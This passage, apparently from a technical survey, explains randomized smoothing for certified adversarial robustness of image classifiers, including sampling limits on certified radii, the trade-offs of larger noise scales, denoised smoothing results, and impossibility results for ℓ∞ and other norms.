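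Since q_A cannot exceed 1, the certified radius in *RRISE* cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ). This limit is 1.64σ for δ = 0.05 and 2.33σ for δ = 0.01, and δ has to be below 0.00007 to match the 3.81σ limit of ordinary sampling. Extra noisy copies cannot raise the limit much once the surrogate's own errors determine δ. A stricter guarantee, meaning a smaller γ, lowers the limit because it requires a larger margin.

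*RRISE* certified 70.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at radius 0, compared with 70.9% for sampling with 10,000 copies and the same 25% error allowance. The other main tests use images with an estimated p_A between 0.5 and 0.75, whose radii are below 0.67σ. These results are good evidence that the method works for small radii, but they don't measure how much it loses near the ceiling. Training the surrogate also takes a lot of computation, which the method recoups only after certifying 50,000 to 100,000 images.

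An earlier method, *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), also trained a surrogate but had no safety margin. With σ = 0.25, it predicted a larger radius than sampling did for about a fifth of the test images, by around 30% on average. These larger radii may still be within the true radius, but nothing guarantees it. The 25% allowance in the main *RRISE* experiments is no stricter than this one-in-five rate, although the appendix also tests allowances of 10%, 5% and 1%.

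*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces noisy images with a calculation. It treats most of the network as linear near the input, calculates how Gaussian noise would spread the network's output scores, and approximates the result with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. It then draws N samples from that distribution, counts how often A has the highest probability, and applies the Clopper–Pearson bound. The ceiling has the same form as before, with N in place of n, and is 3.79σ for the settings in the experiments. The draws take almost no compute, so N could be a billion, which would raise the ceiling to 5.66σ.

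But the bound applies to the approximation, not to f. A theorem in the paper limits the distance between the Dirichlet distribution and the one it replaces, but the limit contains an unspecified constant, and the certificate does not account for the error. The paper's results suggest the error is very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, ordinary sampling certified 8.4% of images at radius 0 and the new method certified 85.4%. A certificate at radius 0 only requires p_A to be above one half, and 100,000 copies are enough to estimate p_A to within about half a percentage point. So for roughly three-quarters of the images, the new method put p_A above one half when direct measurement did not. Its figure cannot be a valid lower bound on p_A, so the higher ceiling is not a real gain in certified robustness.

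Zargarbashi and colleagues are more explicit about what they give up. Their proxy certificate approves or rejects an input at one fixed radius r. It adds noise to the input once, runs the network, and approves the input if the score for the predicted class is above a threshold. They set the threshold using a few hundred unlabelled images already certified by sampling. The proxy can approve an input whose prediction an attacker has changed, but they guarantee that this happens at most 5% of the time, averaged over inputs. Unlike the guarantee of *RRISE*, this one covers inputs that an attacker has moved by up to r, provided the original images come from the right distribution. But the error rate can exceed 5% for a particular class or kind of image.

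On ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, the proxy approved 56% of images, while sampling with 2,000 copies certified 70%. The proxy used 51 network runs instead of 2,000, and 50 of them were for choosing the label. At r = 0.5, the proxy approved 29% of images and sampling certified 55%. The proxy has no reported result at r = 0.75.

The missing result follows from another ceiling, this time in the number of calibration images. With m such images, the rule for choosing the threshold counts at least one false approval in m + 1, and this has to be below the 5% target after a correction for the attack. That is possible only if

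r ≤ σ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − Φ⁻¹(1/(m + 1))).

For m = 500 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.62, and reaching 0.75 would take about 1,200 images. Zargarbashi and colleagues reached 0.75 with a variant that draws many noisy copies of each calibration image rather than of each new input. With a vision transformer, a different kind of network, the variant approved 21.5% of images using 5,000 copies per calibration image and 38.9% using 20,000.

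### Why the average certified radius is misleading

Many papers compare methods by their average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using this metric, mainly because it rewards improvements on images that are already easy. The slope of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.5σ when the vote is tied, but it exceeds 1,000σ as p_A approaches 1. With 100,000 copies, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another.

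The average also depends on n, and changing n can change which classifier looks better. Sun and colleagues consider a balanced two-class problem with σ = 1. One classifier always returns the same class, so it is right on half the images and gets the largest radius that n samples can certify on each of those. The other has p_A = 0.9 for the correct class on every image.

| Noisy copies | Average radius, constant classifier | Average radius, p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
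|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 noisy copies, the useless classifier always has the larger average radius. Its average is half the largest radius that sampling allows, which grows without limit as the number of copies increases, while the other classifier's average can never exceed 1.28.

This bias seems to have affected how researchers train networks. Sun and colleagues compared plain training on noisy images with newer methods that have higher reported average radii. On CIFAR-10, the newer methods produced more images with p_A close to 1 but also more with p_A close to 0, so they gained on easy images and lost on hard ones. To test whether this trade-off alone could explain the higher averages, Sun and colleagues went back to plain noisy training, but dropped the hard images partway through, gave extra weight to the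 easy ones, and trained on noise chosen to fool the network on those easy images. This produced the highest average certified radius yet reported on CIFAR-10.

A gain in average radius may therefore mean only that more images have reached the sampling ceiling. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of p_A across the test set, which shows how a method performs on both hard and easy images.

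## What a larger noise scale gains and costs

With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, so a much larger radius requires a larger σ. Doubling σ would double the radius if p_A stayed the same, but p_A usually falls as the noise gets stronger, so the radius grows only if p_A falls slowly enough.

Since R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), doubling σ increases the certified radius R only if Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by less than half. For an image with p_A = 0.99 at σ = 0.25, moving to σ = 0.5 therefore increases R only if the new p_A is above 0.878. If p_A starts at 0.9, the new value has to be above 0.739. For a linear classifier, doubling σ always halves Φ⁻¹(p_A), so R stays the same.

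Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet classifier for each noise scale and recorded which one did best at each radius.

| Radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

(Their own table gives σ = 0.5 for radius 2.0, but the sampling ceiling at σ = 0.5 is 1.91. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, pair the same 19% with an ordinary accuracy of 44%, which is the figure for σ = 1.)

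Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 makes a certified radius of 3.0 possible but lowers accuracy on unattacked images by 23 percentage points.

### Why stronger noise lowers p_A

Adding enough noise to an image with σ = 0.25 turns it into one with σ = 1. Any method that can label the noisier images can therefore label the less noisy ones equally well by first adding the missing noise. So the best achievable accuracy on noisy images cannot rise with σ. Jeong and Shin (2023) make the same point in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* using mutual information, which measures how much information a noisy image contains about its label.

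This argument applies to the average over all images. For a single image, p_A can rise with σ, for example if f tends to assign that image's class to any very noisy input.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* measured the effect on CIFAR-10, using a separate network trained on noisy images for each σ. The third and fifth columns below are calculated from the other figures.

| σ | Average radius, correctly classified images | The same in units of σ | Average radius, all images | Implied accuracy |
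|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.34 | 2.8 | 0.28 | 82% |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.2 | 0.42 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 64% |
| 1.0 | 1.07 | 1.1 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 35% |
| 2.0 | 1.40 | 0.7 | 0.38 | 27% |
| 3.0 | 1.80 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 18% |

On the images that g still classifies correctly, the radius grows much more slowly than σ. A radius of 2.8σ corresponds to a p_A of about 0.997, and 0.6σ to about 0.73. The average radius over all images, counting errors as zero, peaks at a σ between 0.5 and 1 and then falls. Sun and colleagues showed that this average favours easy images, so a measure that gave hard images more weight would probably peak at a smaller σ.

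### How smoothing shrinks a decision region

The decision region of a class is the set of inputs that a classifier assigns to that class. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* explains the losses by comparing the decision regions of f and g.

Take again the two-class classifier that returns A inside a ball of radius ρ and B everywhere else, and a point at distance r from the centre. The noise has a length close to σ√d and is nearly perpendicular to the line from the centre, so by Pythagoras a noisy copy of the point lies about √(r² + dσ²) from the centre. Most copies land inside the ball only if this distance is below ρ, so g's region for A is a smaller ball of radius

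√(ρ² − dσ²).

The smaller ball shrinks to nothing at a critical noise scale of

σ = ρ/√d.

An exact calculation replaces d with the median of a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is about d − 2/3. For ρ = 1, the critical σ is then 0.65 in 3 dimensions and 0.14 in 50, which matches the values in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*. Above the critical σ, A loses the vote even at the centre of the ball, so g never returns A.

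The same limit applies to a region of any other shape that fits inside the ball. Such a region gets no more votes than the ball does at any point, so it vanishes at a noise scale of ρ/√d or smaller.

With c classes, A might win with as little as 1/c of the vote. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* proves that the region has vanished whenever σ exceeds ρ√c/√d. For ten classes this bound is 3.2 times the two-class value, but it is very loose in high dimension. At the frog's 3,072 dimensions, noise vectors vary so little in length that a 6% rise in σ takes A's vote at the centre from 99% to 1%. Letting A win with 10% of the vote instead of 50% therefore raises the critical σ by less than 2%.

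Colour values run from 0 to 1, so every possible image lies within √d/2 of uniform mid-grey. If f's region for A fits inside that ball, these formulas imply that smoothing removes it at about σ = 0.5, whatever the dimension. The table gives results at the centre of such a ball for images the size of the frog, where the radius ρ is 27.7.

| σ | Radius of g's region | Certified radius, exact p_A | Certified radius, 100,000 copies |
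|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24.0 | 17.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 16.6 | 7.6 | 1.52 |
| 0.45 | 12.1 | 3.9 | 1.72 |
| 0.48 | 7.8 | 1.56 | 1.51 |
| 0.49 | 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values in the last column rise and then fall as σ grows. While σ is small, all 100,000 copies land in the ball and the certificate equals the sampling ceiling of 3.81σ. The certificate peaks at about 1.8, near σ = 0.475, and drops to zero soon afterwards. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* reports the same rise and fall, and attributes the rise to the factor σ in the radius formula. For the ball, however, the certificate doesn't rise when p_A is known exactly, so the rise comes entirely from the limit on how close to 1 anyone can prove p_A to be.

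The same holds for every convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. This follows from Ehrhard's inequality, a theorem about how the Gaussian probability of a convex set changes as the set grows. Raising σ can increase the exact certified radius only if the region is not convex. For example, suppose f's region for A contains a small pocket of B close to x. Weak noise rarely reaches past the pocket, so the certified radius is about the distance to it. Stronger noise scatters the copies so widely that few land in the pocket, so the radius can be much larger than that distance.

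Some regions extend to infinity and cannot vanish. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* studies cones, where the half-angle θ is the angle between the axis and the surface. A cone looks the same at every scale, so the amount that smoothing cuts off its tip is proportional to σ. At distance s from the tip, the cone has radius s·tan θ, and the noise perpendicular to the axis has a length of about σ√(d − 1). With two classes, the tip of g's region therefore lies about

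σ√(d − 1)/tan θ

further along the axis than the tip of f's region. For the frog at σ = 0.25, that is 13.9 for a half-angle of 45° but only 0.24 for 89°, which is almost a half-space. With more classes, A can win without a majority, and a very wide cone need not shrink. The paper proves that shrinking occurs, for large enough σ, at half-angles below 83° with CIFAR-10's dimension and number of classes, and below 75° with ImageNet's.

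### Why some classes lose more than others

Networks trained only on clean images fail to recognize most classes under noise. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* smoothed such networks and measured their accuracy on each class. On CIFAR-10, every class had an accuracy of at least 78% without smoothing. At σ = 0.25, at least eight of the ten classes had an accuracy of zero, while the best had 72%. On ImageNet, the median class accuracy fell from 78% without smoothing to 10% at σ = 0.25 and zero at σ = 0.5, while the best class still had 56% at σ = 0.5. This is consistent with most decision regions having vanished and nearly all noisy images falling into the few that remain.

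Training on noisy images repairs much of this damage. With this training, accuracy at σ = 0.25 ranged from 55% on the worst CIFAR-10 class to 89% on the best. At σ = 1, a noisy image lies at a distance of about 55 from the original, well outside the ball of radius 27.7 that contains every possible image. Networks trained this way must therefore have regions that extend far beyond the range of real images, so the limit of σ = 0.5 doesn't apply to them.

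But the gap between classes still widens with σ. At σ = 0.12, the network recognised 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles. At σ = 1, it recognised 22% of cats and 68% of ships. At σ = 3, it recognised an average of 1% of images in the worst class and 41% in the best over several training runs.

A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows why training can't remove the gap completely. Class 1 makes up half of the data and lies at 0. Class 2 has 45% of the data at −a and 5% far away on the other side of 0. Without noise, a classifier can separate the classes perfectly. Once σ exceeds about 2.2a, the noisy copies from 0 and −a overlap so much that class 1 is the better guess even for a point at −a, because 50% of the data comes from 0 and only 45% from −a. With slightly more noise, g gets all of class 1 right but only the distant tenth of class 2. No classifier is more accurate on the noisy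 data, so better training would not remove this imbalance.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* also tested more noisy copies of each image in every training step. At σ = 1, using ten copies instead of one raised the worst class from 22% to 28% and left the best almost unchanged. With 50 copies, the worst class fell to 3% at σ = 1 and from 46% to zero at σ = 0.5. The paper suggests a fundamental problem with this kind of training, but such a sudden collapse could also mean that those particular runs failed.

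### Better training and denoising

A better base classifier can raise p_A at the same σ. This increases the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), but the number of noisy copies still sets its ceiling.

One approach, used by Carlini and colleagues, is to remove the noise with a diffusion model before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. Diffusion models are image generators trained to remove Gaussian noise, which is the kind smoothing adds. The certificate needs no new proof because the theorem assumes nothing about f, which here is the two networks combined.

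Diffusion models take an image that has been multiplied by √α and mixed with noise of variance 1 − α, where α depends on a setting called the timestep. Carlini and colleagues choose the timestep at which (1 − α)/α = σ², multiply the noisy image by √α, and run the denoiser once. Generating images normally takes hundreds of steps, but classifiers were more accurate when the image was denoised in a single step. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first step already uses all the information in the noisy image, and that later steps can only destroy some of it by adding fresh noise.

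On ImageNet, this method certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. At radius 3.0, it certified only 13.1%, and the best earlier method reached 23.4%. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, help to explain the weakness at large radii. If ε is the true noise in units of σ and ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate, the denoised image is

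x + σ(ε − ε̂).

A given error in the estimate therefore does more damage at a larger σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and the denoised image grew steadily with σ.

The gain at small radii doesn't come from denoising alone, because Carlini and colleagues also used a larger classifier and more training data than earlier work. Jeong and Shin provide a fairer comparison by using the same pretrained network on CIFAR-10 in three ways: trained on noisy images, trained to make consistent predictions across noise draws, and placed behind a denoiser. These are the certified accuracies at σ = 1.

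| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy training | 42.2% | 16.9% | 4.0% |
| Consistency training | 43.1% | 22.3% | 8.7% |
| Denoising | 48.6% | 21.9% | 6.4% |

Denoising beats plain noisy training at every radius, but consistency training does slightly better than denoising at the larger ones.

Jeong and Shin also found that the denoised classifier gave no class more than half of the vote for 43.8% of images, and gave a wrong class the majority for another 7.6%. A wrong class can win when the denoiser turns a noisy image into a realistic picture of something else, perhaps because of the background. Jeong and Shin reduced these wrong majorities by retraining the denoiser to give varied outputs where it had been consistently wrong and to support the right class elsewhere. This raised accuracy from 48.6% to 52.6% at radius 0 and from 6.4% to 8.8% at radius 2.0.

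The larger group is harder to fix because some of its images may no longer contain enough information to identify the class. Others may be limited only by the short form of the radius formula. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* notes that the two-probability formula helps most at large σ, where the votes spread over more classes.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) report some of the highest recent certified accuracies for a fixed σ. They search for noise that makes the denoised image hardest to classify, then train the classifier on the resulting images. The table compares their certified accuracies with those of Cohen and colleagues (2019) and Carlini and colleagues (2022). The σ column gives the noise scale for the 2025 results. Where more than one σ could reach a radius, the value is inferred from the ordinary accuracy reported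 with the result.

| Images | Radius | σ in 2025 | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 74% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 54.3% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 1.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 40% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 13.1% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 61% | 79.3% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 43% | 65.5% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 32% | 48.7% | 54.6% |
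| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 22% | 35.5% | 46.6% |

The 2025 ImageNet figures come from 100 images, so each has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 500 images, with a margin of about four points. The 2022 method is still ahead on CIFAR-10 at the two smallest radii, though it used a larger classifier.

The improvement since 2019 comes entirely from higher values of p_A. A radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5 requires a p_A above 0.977, and the share of ImageNet images that certifiably meets this condition rose from 37% to 64%. A radius of 3.0 at σ = 1 requires a p_A above 0.9987, and the share that certifiably meets this condition rose from 12% to 29%.

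*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 8.5% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.25. That radius is 8σ, which no practical number of samples could certify from p_A alone. The certificate instead relies on a network built so that its scores cannot change quickly, and its radius is a quarter of the gap between the two highest scores. The result therefore doesn't change the limits on σΦ⁻¹(p_A). At radius 1.0, the paper's best certified accuracy is 36.8%, lower than the 46.6% in the table.

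Jeong and Shin object to tables that report the result from the best σ at each radius, because no single classifier achieves all of the figures. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) show how much this matters in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. They test the classifiers of Carlini and colleagues at one σ at a time, without retraining, using 10,000 noisy copies per image.

| Images | σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
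|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

No σ is best at every radius. Sun, Mao and Vechev also find that the best σ varies a lot from image to image, which is the reason to let the noise depend on the input.

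On both datasets, σ = 0.5 gives higher certified accuracy than σ = 1 at every radius in the table up to 1.5, even though sampling error lowers its certified accuracy near its ceiling of 1.60. To certify a radius of 1.5 at σ = 0.5, at most 3 of the 10,000 copies can receive another label, while an exact calculation would allow a rate of about 13 in 10,000. At σ = 1, the same radius is only 1.5σ, so sampling error hardly matters. For these classifiers, the larger σ gives higher certified accuracy only at radii that the smaller one cannot certify with 10,000 copies. With more copies, σ = 0.5 might remain better somewhat beyond 1.6.

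## Impossibility results for ℓ∞ and other norms with p above 2

Gaussian noise gives a guarantee in the ℓ2 norm, but much of the research on attacks limits the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm, which lets an attacker change every colour value by a small amount. Cohen and colleagues suspected that some other kinds of noise could protect against other ℓp norms as naturally as Gaussian noise protects against ℓ2, but they left the question open.

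*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) studies the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, using noise drawn uniformly from the interval between −b and b in each coordinate. This certifies an ℓ1 radius of 2b(p_A − 1/2) in any dimension. On ImageNet, the method certified 55% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 25% at 4.0, compared with 48% and 14% for the best earlier method.

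Four papers from 2020 found that, for p above 2, the certified radius shrinks or the noise has to grow. Their assumptions differ considerably, and none of them completely rules out useful ℓ∞ certificates.

### Converting an ℓ2 radius into an ℓp radius

A Gaussian certificate already gives some protection in every ℓp norm. For p of at least 2, any perturbation δ of d coordinates satisfies

‖δ‖₂ ≤ d^(1/2 − 1/p) ‖δ‖_p,

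with equality when every coordinate changes by the same amount. So if R is the certified ℓ2 radius, then g's answer is also safe against every perturbation with an ℓp norm below

R / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

For p above 2, the certified ℓp radius is the ℓ2 radius R divided by d^(1/2−1/p), which is √d for ℓ∞. With Gaussian noise, it is impossible to certify a larger ℓp radius from p_A alone. If a perturbation changes every coordinate equally and its ℓp norm is slightly larger than this radius, its ℓ2 norm is above R. A base classifier whose decision boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to that perturbation can match p_A, yet the perturbation changes the smoothed classifier's prediction.

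The table shows the largest radii that randomized smoothing can certify with 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5, where sampling limits the certified ℓ2 radius to 1.91.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| ℓ3 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| ℓ4 | 0.26 | 0.097 |
| ℓ8 | 0.094 | 0.022 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.034 (8.8/255) | 0.0049 (1.25/255) |

Attacks that change every value by up to 8 or 16 steps are common test cases in computer vision. At this σ, smoothing can certify 8 steps on CIFAR-10 only for images where at most about ten of the 100,000 noisy copies get a different label. On ImageNet it cannot certify 2 steps for any image. An ImageNet image with p_A = 0.9 gets an ℓ∞ radius of 0.42 steps, which does not protect against an attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file, because values in such a file can only change by whole steps. Certifying a full step requires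 a p_A above 0.9988.

The conversion still works reasonably well for small images. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 by dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d. The best method without smoothing in its comparison certified 54.0%. On ImageNet, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 3.04, and even the 2025 classifiers discussed above certified only 29% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0.

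### A limit for independent noise

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that a very common class of noise distributions cannot avoid the division by √d. Noise in this class is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, symmetric around zero, and continuous, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The result applies to certificates that use only the probabilities of the top two classes.

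The proof constructs one bad classifier. With two classes, it works as follows.

Let S be the sum of the noise over all d coordinates, and let s be the threshold for which S ≤ s with probability p_A. The bad classifier sums the coordinates of its input, subtracts the sum for the clean image x, and returns A if the result is at most s. On noisy copies of x, this result is S, so the classifier returns A with exactly the measured probability p_A.

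Now let the attacker add the same small amount h to every coordinate. The sum rises by dh, so A's vote falls to P(S ≤ s − dh). Since S is symmetric around zero, A loses its majority once dh exceeds s, which happens just beyond h = s/d. A perturbation with h in all d coordinates has an ℓp norm of h·d^(1/p), so the largest certifiable ℓp radius is at most

s / d^(1 − 1/p).

It remains to show that s cannot be very large. Independent noise partly cancels when added up, so the variance of S is only dσ². Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity lands far from its mean, given its variance. For a symmetric S, it gives

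1 − p_A = P(S > s) ≤ dσ²/(2s²),

so s is at most σ√(d/(2(1 − p_A))). Substituting this into the limit above gives a largest ℓp radius of

σ / (√(2(1 − p_A)) · d^(1/2 − 1/p)).

If an attacker shifts each of the d coordinates by h, the shifts add up to dh, while the noise in the sum grows only like √d. This difference produces the factor of √d for ℓ∞. The Gaussian certificate has the same factor, so other independent noise can improve on Gaussian noise by at most a multiple that depends on p_A but not on d.

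The multiple can be large when p_A is close to 1, because Chebyshev's inequality is crude that far from the mean. Kumar and colleagues therefore derive a sharper bound for generalized Gaussian noise, whose density in each coordinate is proportional to exp(−(|z|/b)^q) with q of at least 1. Setting q = 1 gives Laplace noise, q = 2 gives Gaussian noise, and very large q approaches uniform noise. For this family, a Chernoff bound, which uses the fact that large values are exponentially rare, replaces Chebyshev's inequality. The ℓp radius is then at most

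(2σ / d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · (√ln(1/(1 − p_A)) + √ln(1/p_B)),

unless one of the probabilities is absurdly close to 0 or 1. The table compares the two limits with the Gaussian certificate for two classes. All values are in units of σ/d^(1/2 − 1/p), and the last row is the sampling ceiling for 100,000 copies.

| p_A | Gaussian certificate | Limit, any independent noise | Limit, generalized Gaussian noise |
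|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 2.24 | 6.07 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 7.07 | 8.58 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 22.4 | 10.5 |
| 0.99993 | 3.81 | 85 | 12.4 |

In the last row, the sharper limit is a bit over three times the Gaussian certificate. For ImageNet at σ = 0.5, it allows an ℓ∞ radius of at most 4.1 steps, while Gaussian noise certifies 1.25.

Even a threefold gain is probably impossible in high dimension. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent noise values is close to normal, so s is close to σ√d·Φ⁻¹(p_A) and the limit s/d^(1 − 1/p) is almost exactly the Gaussian certificate. For a fixed noise distribution and a fixed p_A, the possible improvement over Gaussian noise therefore tends to zero as d grows.

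The assumption of finite variance excludes heavy-tailed noise such as Cauchy noise, whose average does not concentrate as d grows. A threshold on the sum therefore does not reliably detect a constant shift in every coordinate, but other classifiers do. Each shifted coordinate provides a little independent evidence of the shift, and with enough coordinates the best test detects it almost every time. So no fixed distribution, applied independently to each coordinate, can keep a constant ℓ∞ radius as d grows.

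### Uniform noise and the role of shape

An ℓ∞ ball is a cube, so noise drawn uniformly from a cube might seem the right choice for ℓ∞. It is in fact much worse than Gaussian noise. Kumar and colleagues show that uniform noise on the cube with half-width b, where σ = b/√3, can certify an ℓp radius of at most

2b / d^(1 − 1/p) = 2√3σ / d^(1 − 1/p).

For noise uniform on a cube of side 2b, the divisor in the ℓ∞ limit is d instead of √d. If the cube moves by h in every coordinate, the old and new cubes overlap in only (1 − h/2b)^d of their volume, which is already below one half at h = 2b/d. A classifier can return A on the part that only the old cube covers and B on the part that only the new cube covers. This works even if p_A is exactly 1, since the noise never samples points outside the old cube. At σ = 0.5, the limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.14 pixel steps of 1/255.

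They also give a limit of 2b/d, in every ℓp norm, for noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ1 ball of radius b. They call this an even stronger bound, but the comparison depends on whether the noise is measured by b or by its standard deviation. In high dimensions, each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of about √2·b/d, so the limit is about 1.41σ, which does not shrink with dimension when σ is fixed. The limit is therefore weak for ℓ∞, where the other results in this section suggest that the true radius is far smaller.

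Yang and colleagues explain why matching the shape of the noise to the shape of the ball fails. They prove that for inputs where the vote is almost tied, the best noise has the shape of a Wulff crystal, a term from physics for the crystal shape with the least surface energy. The Wulff crystal for ℓ1 is a cube, which is consistent with the success of uniform noise for that norm. For ℓ∞ in high dimension, it is a complicated solid that a sphere approximates to within a constant factor. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, spherically symmetric noise certified more ℓ∞ robustness than cube-shaped noise.

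The limits above hold for a given p_A, so a new distribution could still increase the radius by raising p_A, if networks classify more reliably under its noise. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by retraining a network for each of several generalized Gaussian distributions. The top-class probability depended on σ and hardly at all on the distribution's shape. They compared only the image with the median certificate for each network, but the result makes it unlikely that any member of this family has a large advantage of this kind.

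### How large the noise must be

Blum and colleagues allow any noise distribution, including those with dependent coordinates, as long as it is the same for every input. They fix the radius and ask how much noise is needed to certify it, rather than fixing σ and bounding the radius.

Let r be the desired ℓp radius and Δ a number between 0 and 1. Whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than Δ in probability, the smoothed classifier g must keep the same prediction under every perturbation of ℓp norm up to r. This must hold for every base classifier and every input, as in the theorem of Cohen and colleagues.

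The requirement implies that every permitted perturbation moves the noise by a total variation distance of at most Δ. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set. Suppose a permitted perturbation δ moves the noise by more than Δ. Then some set U has probability u after the shift and more than u + Δ before it. Let f return A with probability 1 − u/2 on U and 1/2 − u/2 elsewhere, and B otherwise. Then A gets more than 1/2 + Δ/2 of the vote at x, so its lead exceeds Δ, but it gets exactly half at x + δ. The tie can go to B, which violates the guarantee.

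In one dimension, this means that the noise has to be spread out. Suppose a shift of h changes the probability of every set by at most Δ, and divide the line into intervals of width h, so that the shift moves each interval onto the next. Start far out, where the intervals have almost no probability, and move one interval at a time towards any chosen interval. The increases in probability add up to at most Δ, because the intervals just before each increase form a single set, whose probability the shift can change by at most Δ. So no interval of width h contains more than Δ of the probability.

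The noise therefore needs at least 1/Δ such intervals, and its typical size must be of order h/Δ. With a separate argument for large Δ, Blum and colleagues obtain

average of (noise)² ≥ (h²/200) · (1 − Δ)/Δ².

The argument extends to d dimensions by using perturbations with a small ℓ∞ norm but a large ℓ2 norm. A perturbation that changes every coordinate by +r or −r has an ℓ∞ norm of r and an ℓ2 norm of r√d, so the one-dimensional result applies along its direction with h = r√d. When d is a power of two, d of these sign patterns are mutually perpendicular. Given such a set for d coordinates, replacing each pattern v with (v, v) and (v, −v) produces a set for 2d. For other values of d, the largest power of two below d still gives more than d/2 perpendicular directions.

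By Pythagoras, the average squared length of the noise is at least the sum of its average squares along these directions. For general p, the result is

average of ‖noise‖₂² ≥ (r² d^(2 − 2/p)/800) · (1 − Δ)/Δ².

Dividing by d gives an average per coordinate of order d^(1 − 2/p) r²(1 − Δ)/Δ². For ℓ∞, the variance must therefore grow in proportion to d, and the noise scale in proportion to √d.

A few very noisy coordinates could make the average variance high even if most coordinates have little noise. To rule this out, Blum and colleagues remove the noisiest coordinate and apply the same result to the remaining d − 1. The requirement still holds because the attacker can leave the removed coordinate unchanged. Repeating the step shows that 99% of the coordinates need a variance of the same order, with a smaller constant.

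Gaussian noise nearly matches this minimum in its dependence on d. A noise scale of 4.5(r/Δ)d^(1/2 − 1/p) keeps the total variation distance within Δ. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying ℓ2 robustness and dividing the radius by √d is almost the best way to use smoothing for ℓ∞.

The constants in the lower bound are not optimized. On ImageNet with r = 8/255 and Δ = 0.5, which with two classes means a p_A of 0.75, Gaussian noise needs a σ of 18 to certify this radius, far more than any network could tolerate. For arbitrary noise, the theorem requires a typical size of only 0.61 per coordinate, or 0.06 if the bound has to apply to 99% of the coordinates. Networks handle noise of that size fairly well. The theorem therefore establishes how the noise must grow with d, but at the size of real images it does not rule out a distribution far better than the Gaussian.

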